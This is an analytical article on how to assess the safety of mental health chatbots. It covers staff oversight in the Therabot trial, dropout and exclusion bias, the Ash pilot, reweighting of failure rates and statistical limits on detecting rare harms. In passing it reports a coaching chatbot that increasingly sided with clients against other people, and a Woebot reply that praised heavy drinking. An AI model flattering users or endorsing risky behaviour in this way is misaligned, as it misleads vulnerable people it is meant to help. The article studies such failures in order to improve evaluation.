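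When people stop using a chatbot, they receive fewer risky replies, so the total harm tends to fall. Suppose a million people download a chatbot that sends one risky reply per 2,000 messages, the rate at which Therabot's staff made corrections. If everyone sent 260 messages, they would receive 130,000 risky replies. If 96% of them left after 10 messages and only 4% reached 260, the total would be about 10,000. But the 4% who stayed would receive 5,200 of these, more than half. Their individual risk would be the same as before, about 13 risky replies per 100 people. The average over all downloads would be about 1 per 100, which would understate the risk to regular users by a factor of 13.

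The people who stay also differ from those who drop out. In the eating-disorder meta-analysis, the odds of dropping out were more than four times as high in a self-guided programme as in the control group among people not selected for symptoms. Among people with a diagnosable disorder, dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups. If a public chatbot follows the same pattern, its long-term users will be more ill than the people who download it.

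Surveys also miss harm when the people harmed have already left. Birk and colleagues list "distressing disengagement" among the harms that studies track inconsistently. Suppose a chatbot upsets 100 of its first 1,000 users, and all but one of those 100 leave within two weeks. If 39 of the other 900 are still there on day 15, a survey of the 40 remaining users will put the rate of upset at 2.5%, when the true figure is 10%. To avoid this error, the developer would have to contact people soon after they stop using the chatbot, including those who sent only a few messages.

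In a trial, staff can call a participant who falls silent after a worrying message. The operator of an anonymous app usually can't tell whether a silent user has recovered, lost interest or come to harm. Trials also manage how participants stop using a chatbot, whereas nobody does this for someone who deletes a public app. Heinz told Valley News that some users had formed a bond with Therabot and were disappointed when the trial ended, and that the team builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study.

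### Estimating the result without staff

Researchers can estimate part of what their staff prevented if they plan for it before the trial. They should log every intervention, including reminders and technical help, with the time, the messages that prompted it, who noticed the problem, what that person did and how the user responded. The log should also record whether an automatic alert had already gone off. For example, if software flagged 12 of 15 people in danger before staff noticed them, the other three depended on a person reading their messages.

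Clinicians who do not work for the developer should then judge what would probably have happened without each intervention. To blind them, the researchers can cut each transcript just before the staff acted and mix these transcripts with others in which nobody intervened. Two clinicians separately rate the likelihood and severity of harm in each transcript, and a third settles disagreements. If they rate some transcripts without an intervention as showing as high a risk of harm as those with one, the staff probably missed something.

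*Safety and User Experience* (2025) describes a trial close to this design, in which 81 people used a version of the chatbot Woebot with generative AI for two weeks. Two members of the study team read each of its 2,207 generated replies, and the principal investigator settled disagreements. They found no medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. Four replies were undesirable in other ways, such as one that told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". However, the reviewers belonged to the study team, and they checked whether replies broke set rules, not what the replies might lead to. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 2,207 replies rules out a violation rate above about 1 in 740, if the replies were independent. At Therabot's rate of 1 in 2,000, about a third of studies this size would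 find no violations, so the result does not show that Woebot was safer than Therabot.

The researchers should report the harms that occurred with staff present and estimate how many would have occurred without them. Suppose clinicians judged that 5 of the 28 staff interventions in the Therabot study had probably prevented harm (an invented number, since no such review has appeared). The report would give the harms that occurred, then add 4.7 per 100 users to estimate the total for the same group without staff. It should also give the full range for that addition, from zero if none of the interventions prevented harm to 26 per 100 if all of them did. Even a range this wide is more useful than a statement that no one was hurt.

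Transcripts can't show the effect of reminders or of being watched, because both affect every participant. Researchers can measure the effect of reminders by randomly assigning some participants to receive none, while continuing emergency monitoring for everyone. The Therabot study already offers limited evidence, because it sent no reminders in its second four weeks. Researchers could compare messages, corrections and safety interventions between the two periods, though some of any change would come from participants losing interest over time.

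### Specifying human oversight

Developers often describe a product as having a "human in the loop", which can mean anything from a clinician who approves each reply to an employee who checks a complaints inbox once a week. Birk and colleagues argue that the phrase should not count as a safety claim unless the developer specifies who is in charge, how much of the conversation they see, when they step in and which changes they may make to a user's care. The table gives these details for the Therabot trial and for an AI coaching tool from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. Scult and colleagues, who all work for, advise or collaborate with the company, describe the tool's use in 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

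| Question | Therabot trial | Grow Therapy's coaching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches? | Clinicians and researchers on the study team | The client's own therapist, and clinicians who check quality |
| What do they see? | Every message to and from the chatbot | Therapists can open their clients' conversations; quality reviewers read a subset, chosen mostly for low scores or safety events, plus a random sample |
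| When do they act? | In near real time | Therapists after an alert, quality reviewers after the conversation |
| With what authority? | They can call or text participants and correct what the chatbot told them | Therapists can switch the tool off and decide whether to reopen a paused conversation; reviewers' findings lead to changes in the software |

Both descriptions leave gaps that a buyer or regulator should ask about. Scult and colleagues do not give a deadline for a therapist to respond to an alert, or the share of conversations that clinicians read. Therapists can open conversations, but a busy therapist may rarely do so. For Therabot, the obvious question is who was on duty overnight, because the team noticed that use rose at times such as the middle of the night. A developer that promises "24-hour monitoring" should state how many people are on duty at 3 a.m. and how long they take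 to reply.

The timing of a review determines which harms it can prevent. Therabot's staff corrected replies after participants had received them, so they could not have protected a person who acted at once on bad advice. Valley News reports that Vermont passed a law in June 2026 requiring a licensed professional to check any mental health advice written by AI before the patient sees it. Checking beforehand can protect that person too, but the user has to wait for an answer, and the reviewer still has to stay alert through long runs of acceptable replies.

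### What automatic detection can replace

Detecting crises is only one part of what these staff do, though some developers argue that automatic crisis detection makes most of them unnecessary. Software can read every message at any hour without fatigue, and it costs far less than 2,100 reviewers. It also prevents some failures. HopeBot, a chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. A separate crisis detector might have caught that failure.

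| What staff do | What software can take over | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bad replies | Blocking or scoring replies for known faults | Recognising new kinds of fault, and following up with users who may have acted on bad advice |
| Contact people in danger | Flagging messages, pausing the chat, showing crisis numbers | Calling the user, judging the danger and arranging care |
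| Help confused users | Answering common questions | Noticing a misunderstanding that the user hasn't mentioned |
| Remind people to continue | Sending the reminders | Making users feel accountable to somebody |
| Influence users by being present | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Grow Therapy's tool relies heavily on automation. While one language model writes a reply, a second checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the danger seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis numbers and notifies the therapist. A third model scores every conversation for quality. Human reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in the conversations this model flagged as in the others, so its flags help them choose which conversations to check, but they also found poor conversations that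 it had passed.

The clinicians found two faults that the automatic layers had not resolved. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need. The coach was also siding with clients in conflicts with other people, increasingly so as a conversation went on, because it picked up the client's view from earlier messages in its memory. The company adjusted the alert threshold and shortened the memory, and reports that both problems then diminished. A detector that checks clients' messages for signs of crisis would not have found the second fault, because clients who are pleased to hear that a friend is to blame do not show such signs.

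Alerts also create work. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), a pilot study that excluded higher-risk users, 8% of participants set off at least one automatic alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and decided that none required a phone call. At that rate, a million users would produce at least 80,000 alerts, and somebody would have to read them to find the few urgent ones. Grow Therapy can send its alerts to a therapist who already knows the client. Most users of a public chatbot have no such therapist, so its developer must either employ people to respond or show users in danger only a crisis number.

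## Finding out which users the study left out

The number of alerts a public chatbot produces depends on who uses it. The pilot study in which 8% of participants set off an alert had excluded higher-risk users, as many trials do. A reader can find out whom a study left out from its exclusion criteria and its participant flow diagram, which counts the people remaining at each stage from first contact to final analysis. The reader can then compare the people in the final analysis with those who will use the product.

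### Exclusion criteria

The public registry entry for the Therabot trial, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, lists the exclusion criteria. The researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and people "currently being treated for active suicidality".

A reply that helps most users can be dangerous for people in these groups. Encouragement to start an ambitious project may help someone with depression but worsen a manic episode, and a chatbot that validates whatever a user feels may strengthen a delusion. The 13 corrections that Therabot's staff made therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would need correcting with these users.

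The criterion about suicidality is ambiguous. Read literally, it excludes suicidal people who are in treatment but admits those who are not, and people without treatment are an obvious market for a therapy chatbot. But the researchers measured suicidality with the Columbia scale (C-SSRS), a standard set of questions, so they may have excluded anyone whose answers indicated danger. Either way, suicidal thoughts still occurred during the trial and were among the reasons for the staff's 15 safety interventions.

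A criterion also works only as well as the method of applying it. People may hide suicidal thoughts on a form, and some people with bipolar disorder do not yet know that they have it. Researchers usually screen once, at entry, so they cannot exclude someone who becomes ill in week five. Readers should find out how the researchers checked each criterion and whether the released product includes the same check, because without it, people who were excluded from the study can download the product.

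### The Ash pilot

Ash is a generative mental health chatbot available from an app store. In 2025 its maker, Slingshot AI, recruited US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and followed them for up to a year. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present the results as real-world evidence in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*. Hull and Zhang work for the company. Participants could use Ash as much or as little as they liked, which resembles public use, but the people analysed were a small and unusual part of those who applied.

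The team reviewed 1,808 user records. Fraud checks, refusals and technical faults removed 963 of them, leaving 845 people. Another 546 did not meet the clinical criteria, and the team analysed the remaining 299, about one in six of the original records.

Some of the fraud checks probably also removed genuine users. The team rejected people who finished the questionnaire unusually fast, failed an attention check, already used Ash, or wrote something like "idk" when asked for their main goal. Online studies need such checks, but poor concentration is a symptom of depression, and many people probably open a mental health app without a clear goal.

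Applicants could fail the clinical criteria by being too well or too ill. The team excluded people as too well if they scored below 10 on both the depression scale, which runs to 27, and the anxiety scale, which runs to 21. It excluded people as too ill if they had a psychotic disorder, a severe alcohol or drug problem, or suicidal thoughts that went as far as considering a method. Hull and colleagues do not say in the text of their paper how many of the 546 were in each group, which makes it hard to tell whom the pilot left out. If 500 were too well, the pilot covered most of the applicants with serious symptoms. But if 200 were too ill, the team turned away two people as too risky for every three it analysed.

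Because the pilot left out people who were well, its safety result also doesn't cover whether Ash makes healthy people more anxious or dependent. Someone who starts with a depression score of 4 can still get much worse.

Participants also had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, and the first came after two weeks. Anyone who was upset by Ash on the first day and never came back is therefore missing from every symptom result. These people have no separate entry in the numbers above. Since 845 minus 546 is exactly 299, they must be among the 546 or the 963, unless everyone who qualified came back. The same rule inflates the usage figures. Hull and colleagues report that 97% of participants held a session in the first two weeks, but requiring a follow-up almost guarantees a figure like that. Outside studies, most people abandon a mental health app within two weeks.

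Among the participants who remained, symptoms improved and stayed improved:

| Average score | Start (299 people) | 6 weeks (217) | 12 months (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0 to 27) | 15.5 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

At six weeks, 4 of the 217 people had got worse on one of these scales and 5 on the other, or about 2% on each. In an earlier version of the paper, the ten-week rates were 3.8% for depression and 1.2% for anxiety.

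The 2% figure leaves out the 82 participants who did not answer at six weeks. If these participants got worse at the 12% rate that Hull and colleagues quote for people on waiting lists, the figure for all 299 would be about 5%. The team compared people who stopped answering with those who continued and found no statistically significant difference. However, the team's estimate for someone whose last depression score was five points worse is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of dropping out to more than double. The comparison also leaves out people who never completed a follow-up.

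The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement Ash caused. People tend to seek help when they feel worst and then partly recover on their own, as those on Therabot's waiting list did. The team also admitted only people with high scores, so their scores were likely to fall later even by chance. Hull and colleagues found larger improvements than published averages for placebo and spontaneous recovery, but those averages come from people selected differently.

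A missing control group can also hide harm. If participants would have improved by three points without Ash, someone whom Ash made two points worse would still show a one-point improvement.

Even in this screened group, Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, about 1%, as possibly involving a crisis. A developer that relies on screening at entry therefore still needs a way to respond to users in danger.

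### Who uses a public chatbot

General-purpose chatbots have no clinical entry criteria. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025), so the shares convert to the following numbers of people.

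| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one of these signs. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any population this large includes people who are suicidal or psychotic. The figures cover a single week, so the number of people with signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week.

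The measurements are uncertain. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures considerably, and that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 users in every million are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, a total of 0.145% of users. That is almost the same as the published 0.15%, although the true share in this example is only 0.05%.

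The reported figure could equally be too low. If a detector never raised a false alarm but found only half of the people at risk, a reported 0.15% would mean a true share of 0.3%. OpenAI's announcement does not include the detector's rate of false alarms or of missed cases. No detector can find users who never mention their plans. OpenAI also defined the signs of risk itself, with advice from clinicians, and expects its definitions to change, so later figures may rise or fall because the method changed.

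If roughly 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a study that recruited 300 users at random and excluded nobody would have a 64% chance of including none of them. Researchers who want to know how a chatbot affects people at risk of suicide therefore have to recruit such people deliberately, rather than just drop the exclusion criteria.

The next table sets the two trials beside what is known about public use.

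| Group | Therabot trial | Ash pilot | Public use of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People planning suicide | Excluded, at least if in treatment | Excluded | About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users |
| People with psychosis or mania | Excluded if they had active psychosis or bipolar disorder | Excluded if they had a psychotic disorder; bipolar disorder is not on the list | About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users |
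| People under 18 | Excluded | Excluded | Included in the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds described below |
| People with few symptoms | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted, share unknown |

Age is easy to overlook because an adults-only rule seems routine. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. The average participant in the Ash pilot was 42. About 82% were women and 84% were white. In addition, 24% were in psychotherapy and 37% took psychiatric medication, support that a teenager who tells nobody but the chatbot doesn't have.

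### Simulated and expert users

Researchers can also leave out ordinary users without any exclusion criteria by testing a system alone, with simulated users or with experts. Bean and colleagues found that people using a language model named a relevant medical condition only about a third as often as the model did alone.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with human users, often because the user had left out important symptoms. Participants also missed many of the correct suggestions. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in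 a dark room.

Participants also had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the human scores for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing what to do. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount, because the simulation does not identify which scenarios people will find difficult.

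Testing with expert users can be just as misleading. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without. The result is not directly comparable with that of Bean and colleagues, who used different cases and models. But medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible answer, and Bean and colleagues' participants struggled with both.

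The study by Bean and colleagues also left people out, in this case real patients. To limit risk, they had healthy volunteers act out written scenarios. Real patients know more about their symptoms than any script contains, but they may be frightened or in pain, so the gap could be smaller or larger for them.

Three papers from 2026 bear on whether the problem persists, though none repeated the experiment with members of the public. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models became less accurate when they had to question a simulated patient over several turns. On 60 difficult cases, the models reached the right diagnosis 27% of the time, compared with 48% for resident physicians who questioned the same simulated patient. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style and patient-style versions of the same medical scenarios. Across five newer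 models, accuracy was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in the other, so some apparent failures result from how the tester writes the question.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which some prompts mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high with these prompts, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but testers who write only neutral prompts would miss the effect.

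### Recalculating a failure rate for the public

A developer who knows which group is missing can estimate how much it would change the result. The method, called reweighting, multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of public use and adds the results:

public failure rate = (share of studied group × its rate) + (share of excluded group × its rate)

In this invented example, a chatbot sends an unsafe reply in 2 of every 1,000 conversations with low-risk participants. The study excluded high-risk people, who will make up 10% of public users. Nobody has measured the failure rate for them, so the table uses three possible rates. The last column shows the results if high-risk users each have three times as many conversations as other users, which would raise their share of conversations from 10% to 25%.

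| Assumed failures per 1,000 conversations with high-risk users | Public rate if everyone uses it equally | Public rate if high-risk users have three times as many conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 14.0 |

The developer can also start from an overall limit and calculate the rate of unsafe replies it allows among high-risk users. Suppose the developer will release the chatbot only if unsafe replies occur in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 conversations. If high-risk users use the chatbot as much as other users do, their rate must be below 32 per 1,000. If they use it three times as much, their rate must be below 14. A specific threshold is easier to test than the open question of whether the chatbot is safe for people at risk. If clinicians playing high-risk users hold 100 realistic conversations and find unsafe replies in 10 of them, the developer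 has good reason to think the chatbot will exceed the limit.

An acceptable average can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. In the middle row, with equal use, the public rate of 3.8 is within the limit, but high-risk users receive unsafe replies ten times as often as the participants did. The same unsafe reply may also harm them more. A developer should therefore set a limit for high-risk users as well as one for the public as a whole.

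Reweighting can also correct for differences in age or sex if the study included enough people in each group. The earlier version of the Ash paper covers 38 men, too few to reliably estimate a rare harm among men. It covers nobody under 18, so reweighting cannot produce a result for that group.

### Studying people at risk

Researchers have good reasons to exclude people at risk from a first trial. Nobody yet knows how the chatbot fails, and the team may be unable to reach a participant in the middle of the night. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to give informed consent. A waiting list would make people in danger wait weeks for help.

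Excluding people from a trial protects them only while the trial lasts. Once the chatbot is released, they can use it without the staff who would have monitored them in a study, and the first evidence of how it affects them may be an injury. The case for including them therefore gets stronger as release approaches, unless the developer can reliably keep them from using the public product.

Researchers can do some of this work without patients. Hull and colleagues tested Ash's model on ten prompts about delusions, hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, obsessive-compulsive disorder and mania, and collected 100 replies to each. Another language model rated 87.7% of the replies acceptable, and Ash's filters blocked all the rest. This is useful evidence about conditions the pilot mostly excluded, but ten prompts cannot represent how people with these conditions talk over weeks.

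Simulated users allow longer conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user disclosed it. Clinicians who read the 90 resulting conversations largely agreed on which chatbot replies were safe, but gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Tests like this can find failures that a developer can fix before any patient encounters them, but they cannot provide a trustworthy failure rate for the reweighting formula.

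Researchers eventually need to study real patients under close supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026) describes such a study of AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. AMIE interviewed patients about their symptoms before their urgent care appointments, while supervisors watched every conversation live. The supervisors had a written list of criteria for stopping a conversation, but never needed to use it. The patients then discussed AMIE's suggestions with a clinician, who could correct a mistake before it led to the wrong treatment. Eight weeks later, the team checked medical records and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

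A mental health trial could follow the same plan with people at risk of suicide who already have a therapist. The therapist would know about the trial, a clinician would watch each conversation, and the team would log every intervention. These participants would still have more support than people who use the chatbot alone, so the trial would probably understate the harm after release. Researchers could also study the conversations of at-risk people who already use a public chatbot, with their permission. This would not expose anyone to a new product.

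A team that excludes everyone at risk should still record separately how many applicants were too ill, how many were too well and how many never completed a follow-up. The number who were too ill gives the developer a first estimate of the excluded group's share of future users, though people who apply to a study may differ from those who download the app.

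## Checking whether the study could have detected a harm

A study can include every kind of person who will use a product and still miss a harm, either because the researchers did not look for it or because they recruited too few people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many people took part, and for how long. The question about methods comes first because a larger sample does not help if researchers never asked participants about harm.

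### Whether the researchers looked

Published papers often leave unclear whether a study could have detected a harm. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people. In 12 of them (32.4%), the researchers described how they assessed adverse events, and in 8 (21.6%) they reported adverse events as an outcome. Only four studies did both, and three of these tested versions of the same app, Spark. In another three studies, the researchers implied that no harm had occurred but did not explain how they had checked. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have monitored participants without reporting it, but readers cannot assume that they did.

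*Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) gives details of the 23 registered trials that Hall and colleagues describe. Adverse events occurred in six trials, which are the 26% that gave a number. Seven others reported none, two called adverse events "not applicable", and eight did not address them in their main results. Only three of the seven that reported none had given any information about how they would monitor for events. Monitoring was much more thorough in two trials of software classified as a medical device, for which regulators require it.

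*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that researchers reported adverse events in 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps. A later analysis of trials since 2011, described in Social Care Today's *Better studies of mental health apps needed* (2025), found that their overall quality had improved little, though the reporting of adverse events had got somewhat better.

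The way researchers ask about adverse events also affects how many they find. *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* (Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of reporting events within a Finnish trial of a computer game for treating depression. After each of its 28 levels, the game asked patients to describe their experience and mention any adverse events. Patients could also send an email, fill in a web form reached through the game's menu, or telephone. Of the 1,001 patients, 11.3% reported an event in answer to the game's question, 4.1% by email, 1.1% on the web form and 0.4% by phone.

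Some patients who answered the game's question might have sent an email if the game had not asked, so these differences probably exaggerate how much a trial would miss without prompts. Even so, a team that only gave out a phone number could have received almost no reports of adverse events from the same patients. Hall and colleagues also consider unprompted reports unlikely in online trials.

The methods section should state what the researchers asked participants, how often they asked, and whether participants could report harms that nobody had predicted. A depression questionnaire will detect worsening depression, but not that someone has become dependent on a chatbot or stopped taking medication.

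### Participants who drop out

Dropouts can hide harm in a trial, as they can in a survey of long-term users. Gómez Bergin and colleagues found that some participants' reasons for leaving met the definition of an adverse event, sometimes a serious one, although the trial researchers had not recorded them as such. In five trials that reported no adverse events, more people dropped out of the software group than the comparison group.

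A study can also miss harm by counting only the people who drop out, since this omits anyone who was harmed but stayed. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, reviewed 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their mood. In 15 of these studies, the researchers took their reported numbers of adverse events from dropout figures.

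Uneven dropout can make even a randomized comparison hard to interpret. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, the researchers had data on adverse events for 211 of 523 app users (40.3%) and 307 of 522 controls (58.8%). Among those with data, suicidal thoughts were about equally common in the app group (22.7%) and the control group (24.4%). But data were missing for 312 app users, 97 more than in the control group.

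One check is to count every missing participant as having got worse. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which no one who completed the study got significantly worse. Counting the missing participants as worse raised the rate to 11% (four people) in the group using the programme and left it at zero among the controls. The true rate in the programme group could therefore be anywhere between 0% and 11%.

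In a large dataset this assumption is usually too extreme to be useful, but a reader can calculate how badly the missing people would have had to fare to overturn the result. For example, *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* reported that 5.8% of people using unguided programmes got worse, compared with 9.1% of controls. Dropout alone probably does not explain this difference. In those trials, 28.4% of the programme users and 22% of the controls dropped out, and the researchers estimated the missing results statistically. Among users who answered the final questionnaire, 6.1% had got worse. If the missing controls were like the other controls, about 17% of the missing users would have had to get worse for the two groups' rates to be equal, which is nearly three times the rate among users who stayed.

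### Whether the product caused an event

After recording an adverse event, researchers usually try to judge its relatedness, meaning whether the product or the study caused it. For *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* (2024), Allan, Ward and colleagues asked 169 authors for their records of adverse events in studies of digital tools for people with psychosis. Only 34 shared their data, and 16 of those datasets contained no events. The other 18 evaluations, with 1,600 participants, recorded 593 events, and the researchers had judged 29 of them (4.9%) to be related to the tool or the study.

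Allan and colleagues received no judgement for about 329 of the other 564 events, 274 of them from a single American programme, so those 564 were not all judged unrelated. Of the 264 events that were judged, about 11% were judged related. They conclude that the results support the safety of these tools, but four-fifths of the authors did not share data, and the data did not show which events came from control groups.

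Careful monitoring can also raise the share of adverse events judged to be related to the intervention. In the trial of EMPOWER, an app that people with schizophrenia use to track their symptoms, a support worker called participants every two weeks. The team reported 11 adverse events and judged all of them related to the app or the phone. Most were mild increases in distress, which a team that recorded only deaths and hospital admissions would have missed.

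It is hard to judge whether an adverse event is related to an app, because people with a mental illness can get worse with or without one. Researchers can consider when the event happened, whether the person had experienced anything like it before, and what they think caused it. Online trials often lack the personal contact needed to find this out. Gómez Bergin and colleagues also point to dark logic models, in which researchers write down in advance how the product might do harm. For a symptom tracker, they might predict that a chart of bad days will worry some users. If a user then becomes distressed after looking at the chart, the researchers have a specific reason to suspect the app.

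Judging cases one at a time cannot show whether an intervention has made an already common harm more common. Astill Wright and colleagues left relapse out of their pooled figures because its rate, between 40% and 60%, seemed too high for mood monitoring to be the cause. Most of those relapses surely had other causes, but if monitoring had raised the rate from 45% to 50%, the extra relapses would have looked like the others.

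### How many users a rare harm requires

Suppose that the researchers looked carefully and found no cases of a particular harm. The highest rate that remains plausible depends on how many people used the product. If each user independently has a probability p of suffering the harm, then each escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n users escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The rule of three finds the value of p at which a study would have only a 5% chance of recording no cases:

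(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

The Therabot group had 106 users. If a particular harm never occurs in a group that size, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, the group has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^106) of including at least one case. The table gives both figures for larger studies.

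| Users in the study | Highest plausible rate if no case occurs | Chance of at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 2.8% | 66% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Over 99% | 78% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

The rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It also applies to subgroups. If 50 of the 106 users were men, the limit for men alone would be about 6%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general formula that can be used for confidence levels above 95%. At 99% confidence, the 0.05 becomes 0.01, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit for 106 users rises to about 4.3%.

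This assumes that the researchers detected every case. If they detected only a share d of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). In the Finnish trial, 41 of the 148 patients who reported an adverse event (about 28%) did so by email. If a trial with 106 users relied on email and detected the same share of cases, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even if the trial received no reports.

The number of users, n, should also include only people who used the product enough for the harm to occur. Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Initiation, Moderate Engagement* describes a review of 79 app trials in which 92% of participants opened the app at least once, but only 62% completed the required use. If a harm appears only after full use, about 66 people in a 106-person trial with that completion rate could experience it, so the limit is about 4.5%.

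### Harms that are common without the product

The rule of three doesn't help with a harm such as worsening depression, because some participants will get worse in any sizeable study. About 3% to 10% of psychotherapy patients get worse, according to *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*. Researchers therefore need a control group, which the Ash pilot lacked, to estimate how many participants would have got worse anyway.

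They also need far more people than most trials recruit. The number required in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of worsening in the control group and p₂ is the rate with the product. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or roughly 8,000 people in each group.

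| Worsening without the product | Worsening with the product | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | About 8,150 |
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 17% | About 100 |

A trial as large as Therabot's could therefore reliably detect an increase in worsening only if the rate more than tripled. If the true rate rose from 5% to 6%, the trial would have about a 6% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Yet among a million users, that rise would mean 10,000 more people getting worse.

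Even a quite large difference in a small trial may be due to chance. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with university students, worsening was 9.4 percentage points less common after three months with a digital programme than on a waiting list. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21.2 points less common to 2.4 points more common, so the programme might have prevented a lot of worsening or caused a small amount.

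A much larger trial did find a harm of this kind. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) randomly assigned 18,882 US outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care, an offer of extra care management, or an offer of brief online training in skills such as mindfulness and paced breathing. Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 people offered the training harmed themselves, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care, a difference of about 7 people per 1,000. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk in the two groups over time, was 1.29 (97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64).

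The researchers identified patients from health records and automatically assigned all of them to a group, according to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. They then searched medical and death records for self-harm instead of depending on participants to report it. The search included everyone, whether or not they had used the training. Only 39% of those offered the training actively used it.

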